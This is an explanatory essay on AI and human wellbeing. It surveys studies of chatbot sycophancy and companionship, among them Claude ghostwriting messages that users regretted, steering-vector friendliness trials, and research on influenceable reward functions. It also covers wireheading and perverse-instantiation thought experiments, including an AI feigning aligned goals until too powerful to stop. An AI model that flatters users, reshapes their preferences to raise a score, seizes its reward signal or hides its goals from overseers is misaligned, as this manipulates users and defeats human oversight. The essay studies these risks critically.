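Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories about people persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word.

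Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* says that when people ask AI about personal matters, its influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three risks, conversations that the software flagged as moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when the transcript contained signs that a user had already acted against their own values. Many of these users regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and some told Claude "it wasn't me". Approval was above average among users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and most of them expressed no regret.

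Because of this difference, asking users for ratings later may reveal only some of the harm. The man who sent a humiliating message to his ex-girlfriend will know within a day that the advice was bad, but someone who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him may be even more grateful in a year.

The evidence is correlational, though. People who ask for a ready-made message may be pleased to get one, whatever it says, and we don't know how they would have rated a more careful answer. The low approval among those with regrets also results partly from how the conversations were grouped, because regret was often one of the signs used to place a conversation in that group.

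Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push a chatbot towards harmful answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had a Claude model answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. Selecting from more answers did not change the share of harmful ones much. So a reward model doesn't have to inherit the full bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this one didn't correct it either.

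### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on how approval changes over time. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

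The researchers could have written instructions telling the model to be friendly, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. They used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers trained another list of numbers, the vector v, which makes the model friendlier when they add it to the lists at one stage of processing:

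new numbers = old numbers + λv

The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model, Meta's openly released Llama-3.1-70B, acts. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very friendly, and at λ = −1 it is very cold. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily friendlier as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, to either emotional topics or British political issues, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between them are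 less reliable than those within each.

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling that it understood them (0–100) | +10.3 |
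| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Positive mood after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but not always. A smoker may want his twentieth cigarette of the day as much as his first but enjoy it much less.

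In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. If both trends continued linearly, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, though nobody has tested this.

Meanwhile, signs of wanting grew. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster the friendlier the model was. The friendly models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, which a single conversation did not. Over the same period, people felt less understood by the model.

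Liking and wanting did separate in these data, but only modestly. Sadness about conversations ending also rose with the cold models, and most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. The extra rise from friendliness only just reached statistical significance. Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both had increased in 45% of people, while 23% wanted the model more but liked it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more would fall into the second group. The estimate is one in every 11 when emotional talk with a friendly model is compared with political talk with a cold one. Sadness that a conversation is over is much milder than addiction, but a developer who saw only the first day's ratings would not know how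 liking or wanting changed.

### The dose that people like best

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5, below the friendliest setting, which people also liked less. The trial tested only five values of λ, so the true peaks could be at somewhat higher or lower values.

According to the curve, training a chatbot on approval will make it friendlier only up to a point, because claims of deep feeling put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as theirs at λ = 0.28. If a company tried slightly friendlier versions of such a model and kept whichever one users preferred, it would move towards λ = 0.5, which is worrying because attachment was also strongest there. The chatbot might become more flattering too. On an automated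 test, the sycophancy score of Kirk and colleagues' model rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5.

### What happened to people's wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into two scores, emotional health and social health. Friendliness made no detectable difference to either. The trial was large enough to make this informative, with a confidence interval for emotional health of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is smaller than the benefit people got from six weeks off Facebook.

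People in this trial preferred the friendly models but were no better or worse off a month later, so their approval was not a sign of greater wellbeing. A hedonist should also count the small improvement in mood after each conversation, which was real pleasure even though it shrank over the month. On that view, the friendly models did people a little good if the conversations displaced nothing better.

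The choice of topic comes closer to showing a conflict between approval and wellbeing. In the first session, people randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics found the model 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than those assigned to discuss politics. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group's. The comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that political talk improved emotional health and emotional talk left it unchanged, so people who discussed emotional topics may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The difference in emotional health is also tiny, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11, and it concerns what people talked about, not how the chatbot answered them.

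Participants' later ratings gave some warning of this. By the end of the month, the emotional conversations had lost their early advantage in engagement, and people rated them an average of 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones over the whole month. Ratings were a much less reliable warning about friendliness. The friendly models' lead shrank over the four weeks, but they were still ahead at the twentieth session, so a developer who waited until then would still have chosen a friendly model.

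### Heavy users

In another four-week trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

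People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with real people. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is correlational, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and not the amount of use. Although they adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, a breakup during the month could still have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

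The randomised part is hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself affected. In the March 2025 version, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but only after this adjustment. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any harm a more engaging voice might do by keeping people talking for longer. If a voice made each minute slightly better but kept people talking for an extra hour, the adjusted comparison would count only the improvement per minute.

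Across all the groups, people were a little less lonely after four weeks and socialised a little less. Fang and colleagues point out that because every group used a chatbot, they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of holidays or the time of year. Kirk's trial has a similar limitation, since everyone in it talked to some version of the model at least once.

### People who use chatbots as companions

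Neither trial was designed to recruit people who already think of a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 244 of them also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

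Intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few real-world social contacts, especially if they had come to the chatbot mainly for companionship. Stanford (2026) reports that people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with it also tended to report lower wellbeing, although opening up to other people is usually associated with higher wellbeing. But some intense users did well, including those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful. So a company couldn't tell from hours of use alone which of its users were doing badly.

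All of these findings are correlations. People who are miserable and have nobody to talk to have more reason than most to tell a chatbot their secrets, so their misery could explain their use. We would expect the same pattern if companion chatbots harmed isolated people or if isolated people sought them out and were neither helped nor harmed.

Following the same people over time can help separate these explanations. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. If both are true, a developer would see a growing number of loyal users who returned partly because of loneliness the product was making worse. Knowing the order of events makes this more plausible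 than a single survey could, but people still chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Someone whose social life is already deteriorating may start using one and later be lonelier because of that deterioration rather than the chatbot.

### Relief that lasts an evening

Chatbots seem to make lonely people feel better for a while. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes his research on chatbots designed to be caring and friendly. People felt less lonely after a conversation than before it, and the loneliest people benefited most. The effect was gone by the next day, but it returned with each day's conversation for a week.

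Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, objects on the same podcast that relief that wears off overnight and brings people back every day sounds like an addictive technology. He is right that a company could profit from this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the relief is bad for anyone. A painkiller that wears off by morning still gives someone with chronic pain a better night, and they may reasonably take it every evening.

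The month-long trial doesn't contradict De Freitas's findings either. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, most of whom weren't especially lonely, and measured loneliness at the start and end of the month instead of right after each conversation. A chatbot could make every evening easier for a lonely person and still leave her just as lonely in general. A prudential hedonist would count all of that relief towards her wellbeing. Someone who thinks friendship matters in itself would give the relief less weight, but would still have no reason to prefer that she spend those evenings in distress.

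The value of the relief depends mainly on what it replaces. Suppose an hour with a chatbot each evening makes a widow's evening 1 point better, or 7 points a week. If she would otherwise have watched television alone, she gains all 7. If the chatbot makes her just comfortable enough to stop going to a weekly three-hour choir practice worth 3 points an hour, she loses 9 points and is 2 points worse off overall, even before counting the friends she might have made there. She would probably give the chatbot a thumbs-up whether it replaced television or choir practice.

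The trials can't settle this question for heavy users. Kirk and colleagues kept conversations to five to ten minutes, and even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 28 minutes a day. A five-minute conversation is unlikely to replace a social activity such as choir practice. To measure the effect of spending three hours a night with a chatbot, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do so, or pay people who already do to stop.

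## Changing the person instead of the circumstances

The friendlier chatbots in Kirk's month-long trial made the people who used them keener on having an AI companion. The trial wasn't designed to maximise that interest. But a system that maximises a wellbeing score could raise the score by changing what people want, because the score depends on the person who gives it as well as on how their life is going.

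Suppose an assistant asks a man every evening to rate his day from 0 to 10, and its objective is to raise his rating. It could do this by changing his brain chemistry, what he expects of the day or what he cares about.

### Pleasure by wire

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would press a lever to send a brief current through an electrode in their own brains. With the electrode in the right place, they pressed it hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments by Olds and others, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and some that had only an hour a day to eat pressed the lever instead and starved. Olds wrote of "pleasure centres", and wireheading is named after the wires. *Happiness* notes that the word now also covers drugs and other ways of bypassing the circumstances that normally make people happy.

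Unlike rats, people can say whether they enjoy brain stimulation. From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans, work that many now condemn as unethical. One young man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when Heath's team took it away. Another patient said that one button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came, but he most often pressed a different button, which gave him the irritating sense of being about to remember something. In the 1980s, doctors described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She felt aroused but also anxious, and sometimes begged her relatives to limit her access to the device.

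These patients clearly wanted the current, but their reports contain little evidence of bliss. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have argued that many of the famous electrodes produced much more wanting than liking. Berridge also found that rats with almost no dopamine still make the facial expressions that go with enjoying sugar. If people are similar, the "dopamine drip" that often appears in discussions of AI might leave them craving something without enjoying it much, which a hedonist would have to call a failure.

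Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce real enjoyment, though. In 1998 surgeons reported stimulating the left frontal lobe of a sixteen-year-old girl while they looked for the source of her epilepsy. A weak current made her smile and a stronger one made her laugh. She felt amused and attributed it to whatever was in front of her, including the doctors standing around. The amusement was brief. Nobody has shown that stimulation can keep someone intensely happy for years, but these cases don't rule it out.

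### Hibbard's smiling faces

Hibbard planned to give machines their values using a system trained to recognise human happiness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a network trained to tell smiles from frowns might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the plan seems to work. Once the machine can rearrange molecules, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces instead.

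*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes both Yudkowsky and Hibbard and finds Hibbard's answer reasonable. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

But Hibbard's answer covers only the machine's general knowledge of the world, which in a very capable machine would certainly distinguish a smiley from a person. A separate recogniser, which engineers trained earlier on ordinary photographs, produces the reward. It can give a smiley the maximum reward even when the machine has correctly classified it as not a person.

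We have some evidence that recognisers can fail like this. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a search program to create images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns. A network trained on photographs labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The network was good at classifying normal photographs, but the search found images unlike any it was trained on.

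The galaxy of smileys is an unfair objection to Hibbard's proposal, because his machines would also have listened to voices and tried to predict people's long-term happiness. Yudkowsky's later version of the objection is harder to answer. He wrote that even if training excluded every smiley and smiling doll, the machine would still try to make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. A better recogniser of happy faces and voices doesn't help much, because it would also accept a person whose smile had nothing to do with how their life was going.

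### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function for it. He warns of "perverse instantiation", in which the AI achieves the stated goal in a way that its programmers never intended. A summary by John Danaher for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, goes through his examples:

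1. The goal is to make people smile, so the AI paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.
2. The programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.
3. The programmers change the goal to making people happy, so the AI puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and runs them on a permanent loop.

The case of the girl in the operating theatre makes the middle example more plausible than it sounds. Each correction moves the goal one step back along the chain of causes that normally leads from a good joke to a smile. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, makes a similar point about an AI that acts on muscles or brain chemistry instead of on the things in the world that usually make people happy.

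The paralysed face and the electrodes are different kinds of failure, however. Everybody agrees that paralysing a man's face doesn't make him happy, so the AI has satisfied its measure without achieving the goal. But if the electrodes work as described, the man in the last example really does feel wonderful, so a prudential hedonist can't object that the AI measured the wrong thing, at least if his pleasure lasts.

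Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to maximise its own future reward signal. It could leave people out altogether by taking control of the signal and holding it at the maximum. In our example, the assistant would write a 10 in its records every evening without asking the man anything, which would be a failure on every theory of wellbeing.

### When pleasure no longer needs a life

Today, pleasure is a fairly good proxy for happy lives, because people and animals are the only things we know of that can feel it. Anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve lives or help create new ones. That could change if engineers learned to create minds in computers. To produce joy, they could simulate the minute in which a man's girlfriend agrees to marry him and run it again and again, without simulating the years in which the couple met and fell in love.

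An AI that maximises pleasure might also leave out companionship to save computing power. Suppose a simulated mind needs 1 unit of computing power, plus 0.01 units for each other mind it interacts with. A community of 100 minds that all interact then needs 100 + (100 × 99 × 0.01) = 199 units, enough to run 199 solitary minds. If each solitary mind experiences 1 unit of pleasure and company makes a mind 50% happier, the community experiences 150 units in total and the solitary minds 199, so the AI would choose the solitary minds. It would choose the community if company increased pleasure enough, but the choice would still depend on how much computing power interaction required, not on any view about the value of friendship.

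Critics of hedonism conclude that pleasure isn't what matters most. A hedonist might reply that the repeated minute is impossible, because perhaps nothing can feel pleasure without memories, plans and a continuing life. But that claim about consciousness is uncertain. And anyone who finds the repeated minute worthless, and is relieved to hear that it may be impossible, already seems to think that something besides pleasure matters.

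A committed hedonist will accept the conclusion. She can say that if the minute is as joyful the billionth time as the first, it is also as good, and that our distaste comes from imagining boredom that the simulation leaves out. She can add that the best experiences are probably rich and complicated, so a world with the most pleasure might contain minds that keep growing and know each other well. Her position is consistent, and calling the result strange doesn't refute it. But her second point depends on a guess about which minds produce pleasure most efficiently, and if that guess is wrong, she has to prefer the repeated minute.

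Hedonists running a real system could also decide not to act on hedonism's strangest conclusions, because the theory might be wrong. A machine with a fixed instruction to maximise pleasure wouldn't account for that possibility unless its designers programmed it to.

### Getting used to things

An assistant that can't directly alter people's brains can still influence what they expect. Psychologists call people's tendency to drift back towards their usual level of happiness after things get better or worse "hedonic adaptation". In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 comparison subjects and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

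The accident victims' average was about 3.0, though retellings often say they were just as happy. The study also surveyed people only once, so it couldn't track how anyone adapted. Later studies that surveyed the same people for years found that people adapt to some things much more than to others. The newly married tended to return to their earlier level of life satisfaction, while people who became disabled mostly stayed less satisfied.

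A simple model shows how adaptation changes a maximiser's incentives. Suppose a man's satisfaction equals his circumstances minus his expectations, and each month his expectations move 20% of the way towards his circumstances. A new job that improves his circumstances by 2 points makes him 2 points more satisfied at first, 1.6 after a month and about 0.1 after a year. To keep him 2 points above his starting level, the assistant would have to improve his circumstances by a further 0.4 points every month, or nearly 5 points a year, and it would soon run out of improvements to make.

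It could also persuade him each month to expect 0.4 points less than he otherwise would. This exactly cancels the adaptation, so he stays 2 points more satisfied without any further improvement in his life. One conversation wouldn't be enough, because he would also get used to being pleasantly surprised, but an assistant that talks to him every day can easily repeat the persuasion.

If he really enjoys his evenings more because he has stopped comparing them with an impossible ideal, a hedonist should count that as a gain. But his score could also rise because he now uses the numbers differently. If he has forgotten what a good evening is like, he may call a dull one an 8, and the assistant can't tell from the score whether he felt any better.

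### Adaptive preferences

People can stop wanting something as well as stop expecting to get it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences "adaptive" and distinguished them from desires that people change deliberately, as Epicurus's followers did. The fox, by contrast, doesn't notice that being unable to reach the grapes changed his mind about them.

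The economist Amartya Sen worried that adaptive preferences hide deprivation. He cites a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, though Sen thought the widows were generally worse off. Some widows may simply have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer. But an AI that allocated doctors by self-reported health would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

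The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men doing the same job could move on to better-paid work, but women couldn't, and Jayamma seems to have accepted this as the way things were. On a desire theory that counts actual desires, being denied promotion did her little harm, because she didn't want it. Telling her all the facts might not have changed what she wanted, since she already knew that men got promoted. She might also have told a surveyor that she was satisfied with her job, so life evaluation could have missed the injustice too.

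Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as being healthy or taking part in public life. This avoids the problem of adaptation, but someone again has to decide which abilities matter. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that it is often reasonable to satisfy adaptive preferences. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted to having fewer options, but her love of teaching should still count.

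The dancer might also be glad if she found out how her preference had come about. We could similarly ask whether the man would still want so little from his evenings if he learned that the assistant had lowered his expectations to raise a score. This test is sensible for most human influence but less reliable for a system that is good at persuasion, because the system could also influence his answer.

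### Which self counts?

The same difficulty arises whenever an AI can change what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and calming her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who asked for help would be horrified.

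Researchers usually model a decision problem as a series of steps. At step t the world is in state sₜ, the system takes action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state. A fixed reward function R scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and mood. A person in cognitive state θ scores every step with their own function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The total over H steps is then

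Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

but the sum has no definite value until somebody decides which θ to use. It could be the person's state at the start, their state at each step, or their state at the end.

They adapt an example from Parfit in which these answers conflict. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it, and he would hate being one. His assistant can encourage him to write or leave him alone, in which case he lives without poetry and keeps his ambition. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the assistant plans for five years. The ambitious Derek values each year of writing at +10, the unhappy poet values it at −10, and both value a year without poetry at 0.

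| Plan | Score by initial self | Score by current self each year | Score by final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poetry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four years of poetry, then stop | 40 | −40 | 40 |
| Five years of poetry | 50 | −50 | −50 |

The initial Derek wants poetry throughout, so an assistant that serves him would give him five miserable years. An assistant that serves the current Derek would leave him alone. If only the final Derek's opinion counts, the best plan is to keep him writing for four years and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of those years.

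### Why a longer horizon doesn't help

Scoring each year by the person's standards that year can reward an AI for changing those standards, though this method may seem the obvious choice after this example, especially to a hedonist. In another case from the paper, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score seeing the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100.

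Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 20, while converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns 100. So a system that counts only the next two steps would leave him alone, while one that plans for his whole life would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than the best the unchanged person could get, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

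A short horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimises only its immediate score will keep serving clickbait, which scores well today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. A longer horizon can fix the clickbait problem, but it also gives the system time to raise its score by influencing people more slowly.

The formula can't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose Diana is lying on her sofa, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She would score being nudged at −100 now, but at 100 once she was energised. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would be glad that the trainer nudged Diana and appalled that the system converted Bob.

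### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. Each either permits influence that people would probably object to or is so cautious that it often requires the system to do nothing.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The current self at each step | The system converts Bob, because the converted Bob scores later steps highly |
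| The final self | Earlier objections don't count, so it converts Bob even over a single step |
| The initial self | If Bob already believes in conspiracies, it keeps him that way |
| The selves he would have had without the AI | It can't help him improve on that path, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| The current self, with a ban on changing how he develops | Often nothing useful remains for it to do |
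| The current self, one step ahead only | It still serves clickbait, and it can't plan |
| One self that the designers consider correct | They have to choose it, and serving that self may still change him into someone else |
| Every self he could become, each with a veto | Often the only plan without a veto is doing nothing |

The researchers think some current training methods resemble rules in the upper half of the table. Recommenders that learn from each click come close to serving the current self, and chatbots trained on ratings given after an answer come close to serving the final self. On that reading, a flattering chatbot changes the rater's state before they score the answer.

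These small examples use chosen numbers, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They also depend on adding scores from different selves, though we have no good way to check that the converted Bob's 100 is on the same scale as the original Bob's −100. And the scores combine preferences with moods and mistaken beliefs. A hedonist who could measure pleasure directly might defend the current-self rule and accept whatever followed for Bob. The researchers are fairly hopeful, because people often help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count.

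### Would it know that we didn't mean this?

Loosemore argues that the most alarming of these scenarios contradict themselves. He takes the dopamine drip from a *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure. If a person seriously proposed putting everyone on a drip against their will, we would doubt her sanity, so Loosemore sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it. His argument goes roughly like this:

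1. A machine powerful enough to do this would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague and its calculations have to stop somewhere.
2. The programmers would tell it that the plan resulted from a design error.
3. If it carried on regardless, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. No highly intelligent system would tolerate such a contradiction, so it would drop the plan and probably redesign itself to be safer.

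The argument fails at step 3 for a machine with a fixed utility function. Its choices depend on P, the probability it gives each outcome, and U, the score it gives that outcome. Greater intelligence improves P. The programmers' protest may also change P, for example by making it more likely that they will switch the machine off. But if U counts only pleasure, their protest doesn't make the drip less pleasant. The programmers made the mistake when they wrote U, and the machine can know this without having made a mistake in its own reasoning. Similarly, people can learn that a taste for sugar evolved when food was scarce and still enjoy sweet food.

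Bostrom gives the same reply. The AI may understand that we meant something else, but its final goal is to make us happy, so what we meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. He adds that it might pretend to care about what we meant until it was too powerful to stop. This possibility makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety. But as Danaher points out, people who accept this argument have to discount evidence that would normally reassure them, and it is hard to say what could then change their minds.

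Loosemore is more convincing when he says that the argument depends on how engineers build the machine. He contrasts systems that apply explicit logic to an explicit goal with systems in which many weak constraints act together, as he thinks they do in human brains. A system of the second kind may have no single formula to take to extremes. He pointed out in 2014 that nobody had built a logical system with anything close to general intelligence, while about seven billion people were examples of the other kind. Today's language models are closer to the kind he favoured. But his claim that a badly designed machine would redesign itself to be safe is much less convincing, because the machine would judge each redesign by the goal it already had.

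Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine required to check with them first would do that before checking. A goal of getting as much approval as possible gives the machine a reason to change the people who approve, but a rule that it must ask before acting does not. The rule still needs a definition of what counts as influencing people before they answer.

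One online reader told Loosemore that these scenarios were only meant as illustrations. If there are thousands of ways for a pleasure maximiser to go wrong, showing that it wouldn't choose the drip doesn't rule out the others.

### What language models change

When Bostrom wrote, part of the reply to Loosemore was that programmers would have to give a machine its goal before it could understand a word like "happiness", so they would need to define happiness in code. By the time the machine understood what they had meant, it might be too powerful to correct.

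Language models have weakened this argument considerably. A current chatbot can explain why a paralysed grin isn't happiness and why most people would refuse the electrodes, and its developers can still retrain it. The developers can therefore refer to wellbeing in its ordinary sense without defining it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that a machine can understand a request without having the goal of carrying it out. But it suggests that safety researchers may have overlooked a promising approach by dismissing the objection so quickly.

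Carroll's eight rules use only the scores, which are the same for Bob and Diana. A language model can also take into account that Bob's case involves conspiracy theories and Diana's involves exercise, so it can treat them differently, although its judgement may be wrong.

A model can still understand wellbeing without pursuing it, however. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattery could almost certainly have explained why flattery makes for bad advice, but its training rewarded answers that people liked, and it flattered them anyway. A developer who wants a model to act on the ordinary concept of wellbeing has to reward that in training, and most of the available signals still measure somebody's approval.

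The accuracy this requires depends on how the developer intends to use the model. If a machine optimises the whole future for its own idea of wellbeing, that idea must be extremely accurate, because a powerful search would exploit any mistake. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the goal is instead to build an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI mainly needs to reject options such as deceiving or overpowering people, and the essay argues that its other values can then contain more errors.

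Even a perfect grasp of the ordinary concept wouldn't settle Derek's case, because people who understand the word "wellbeing" equally well disagree about whether he should write. Continually updating the model on what its users say they want wouldn't be enough either. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will only ask for more conspiracy theories when it asks him again what he wants.

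## Ways of writing the objective differently

A developer who doesn't trust a pleasure score can change what the score counts, how far into the future it extends, how strongly the system optimises it, or who decides what it means. Researchers have proposed remedies of all four kinds, but most fix only one part of the problem.

### Floors and products

Broadening a narrow measure of wellbeing requires a rule for combining its parts. If the scores for each part are simply added, a system can offset the loss of someone's friends in the total by improving their finances. Ruan and colleagues propose a measure that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, with "non-compensatory" safeguards that would stop gains in one area from hiding a serious loss in another.

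One such safeguard is a floor, which sets a minimum for each part. Another is to multiply the parts instead of adding them. A product is 0 whenever any part is 0, so the system can't get a good score by abandoning one of them. We can compare these rules using the woman whose wellbeing is the sum of her pleasure, satisfaction, relationships and competence. As before, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so her wellbeing is highest when she has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

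| What the assistant maximises | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Relationships | Competence | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of pleasure and satisfaction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same sum, with a floor of 4 under the other two | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Sum of all four, with ten times the weight on pleasure | 9.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.8 |
| Product of all four, with ten times the weight on pleasure | 8.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 17.1 |
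| Product of the first three | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |

The floor works well here. The assistant still optimises only for pleasure and satisfaction, and it pushes relationships and competence down to exactly 4, but she ends up with 19.7 instead of 14.1. Somebody has to check that neither falls below 4, which is easier than scoring them precisely because it's easier to find out whether someone still has friends than how good the friendships are.

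A weighted product, which raises each part to the power of its weight, is much less sensitive to bad weights than a weighted sum. If pleasure gets ten times too much weight, she loses about 3 units with a product and about 7 with a sum. The planner that gave all sixteen waking hours to study, because knowledge had slightly more weight than friendship, would have given 8.4 hours to study and 7.6 to friends if it had used a product with the same weights.

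But multiplying the parts doesn't protect a part that was left out of the product. In the last row, the assistant reduces competence to 0 and splits the 100 units of resources evenly among the other three parts, so each ends up at √(100/3), or about 5.8. The theorem about missing attributes applies to products as well as sums, so better weighting can't make up for leaving competence out, and someone has to notice that it is missing.

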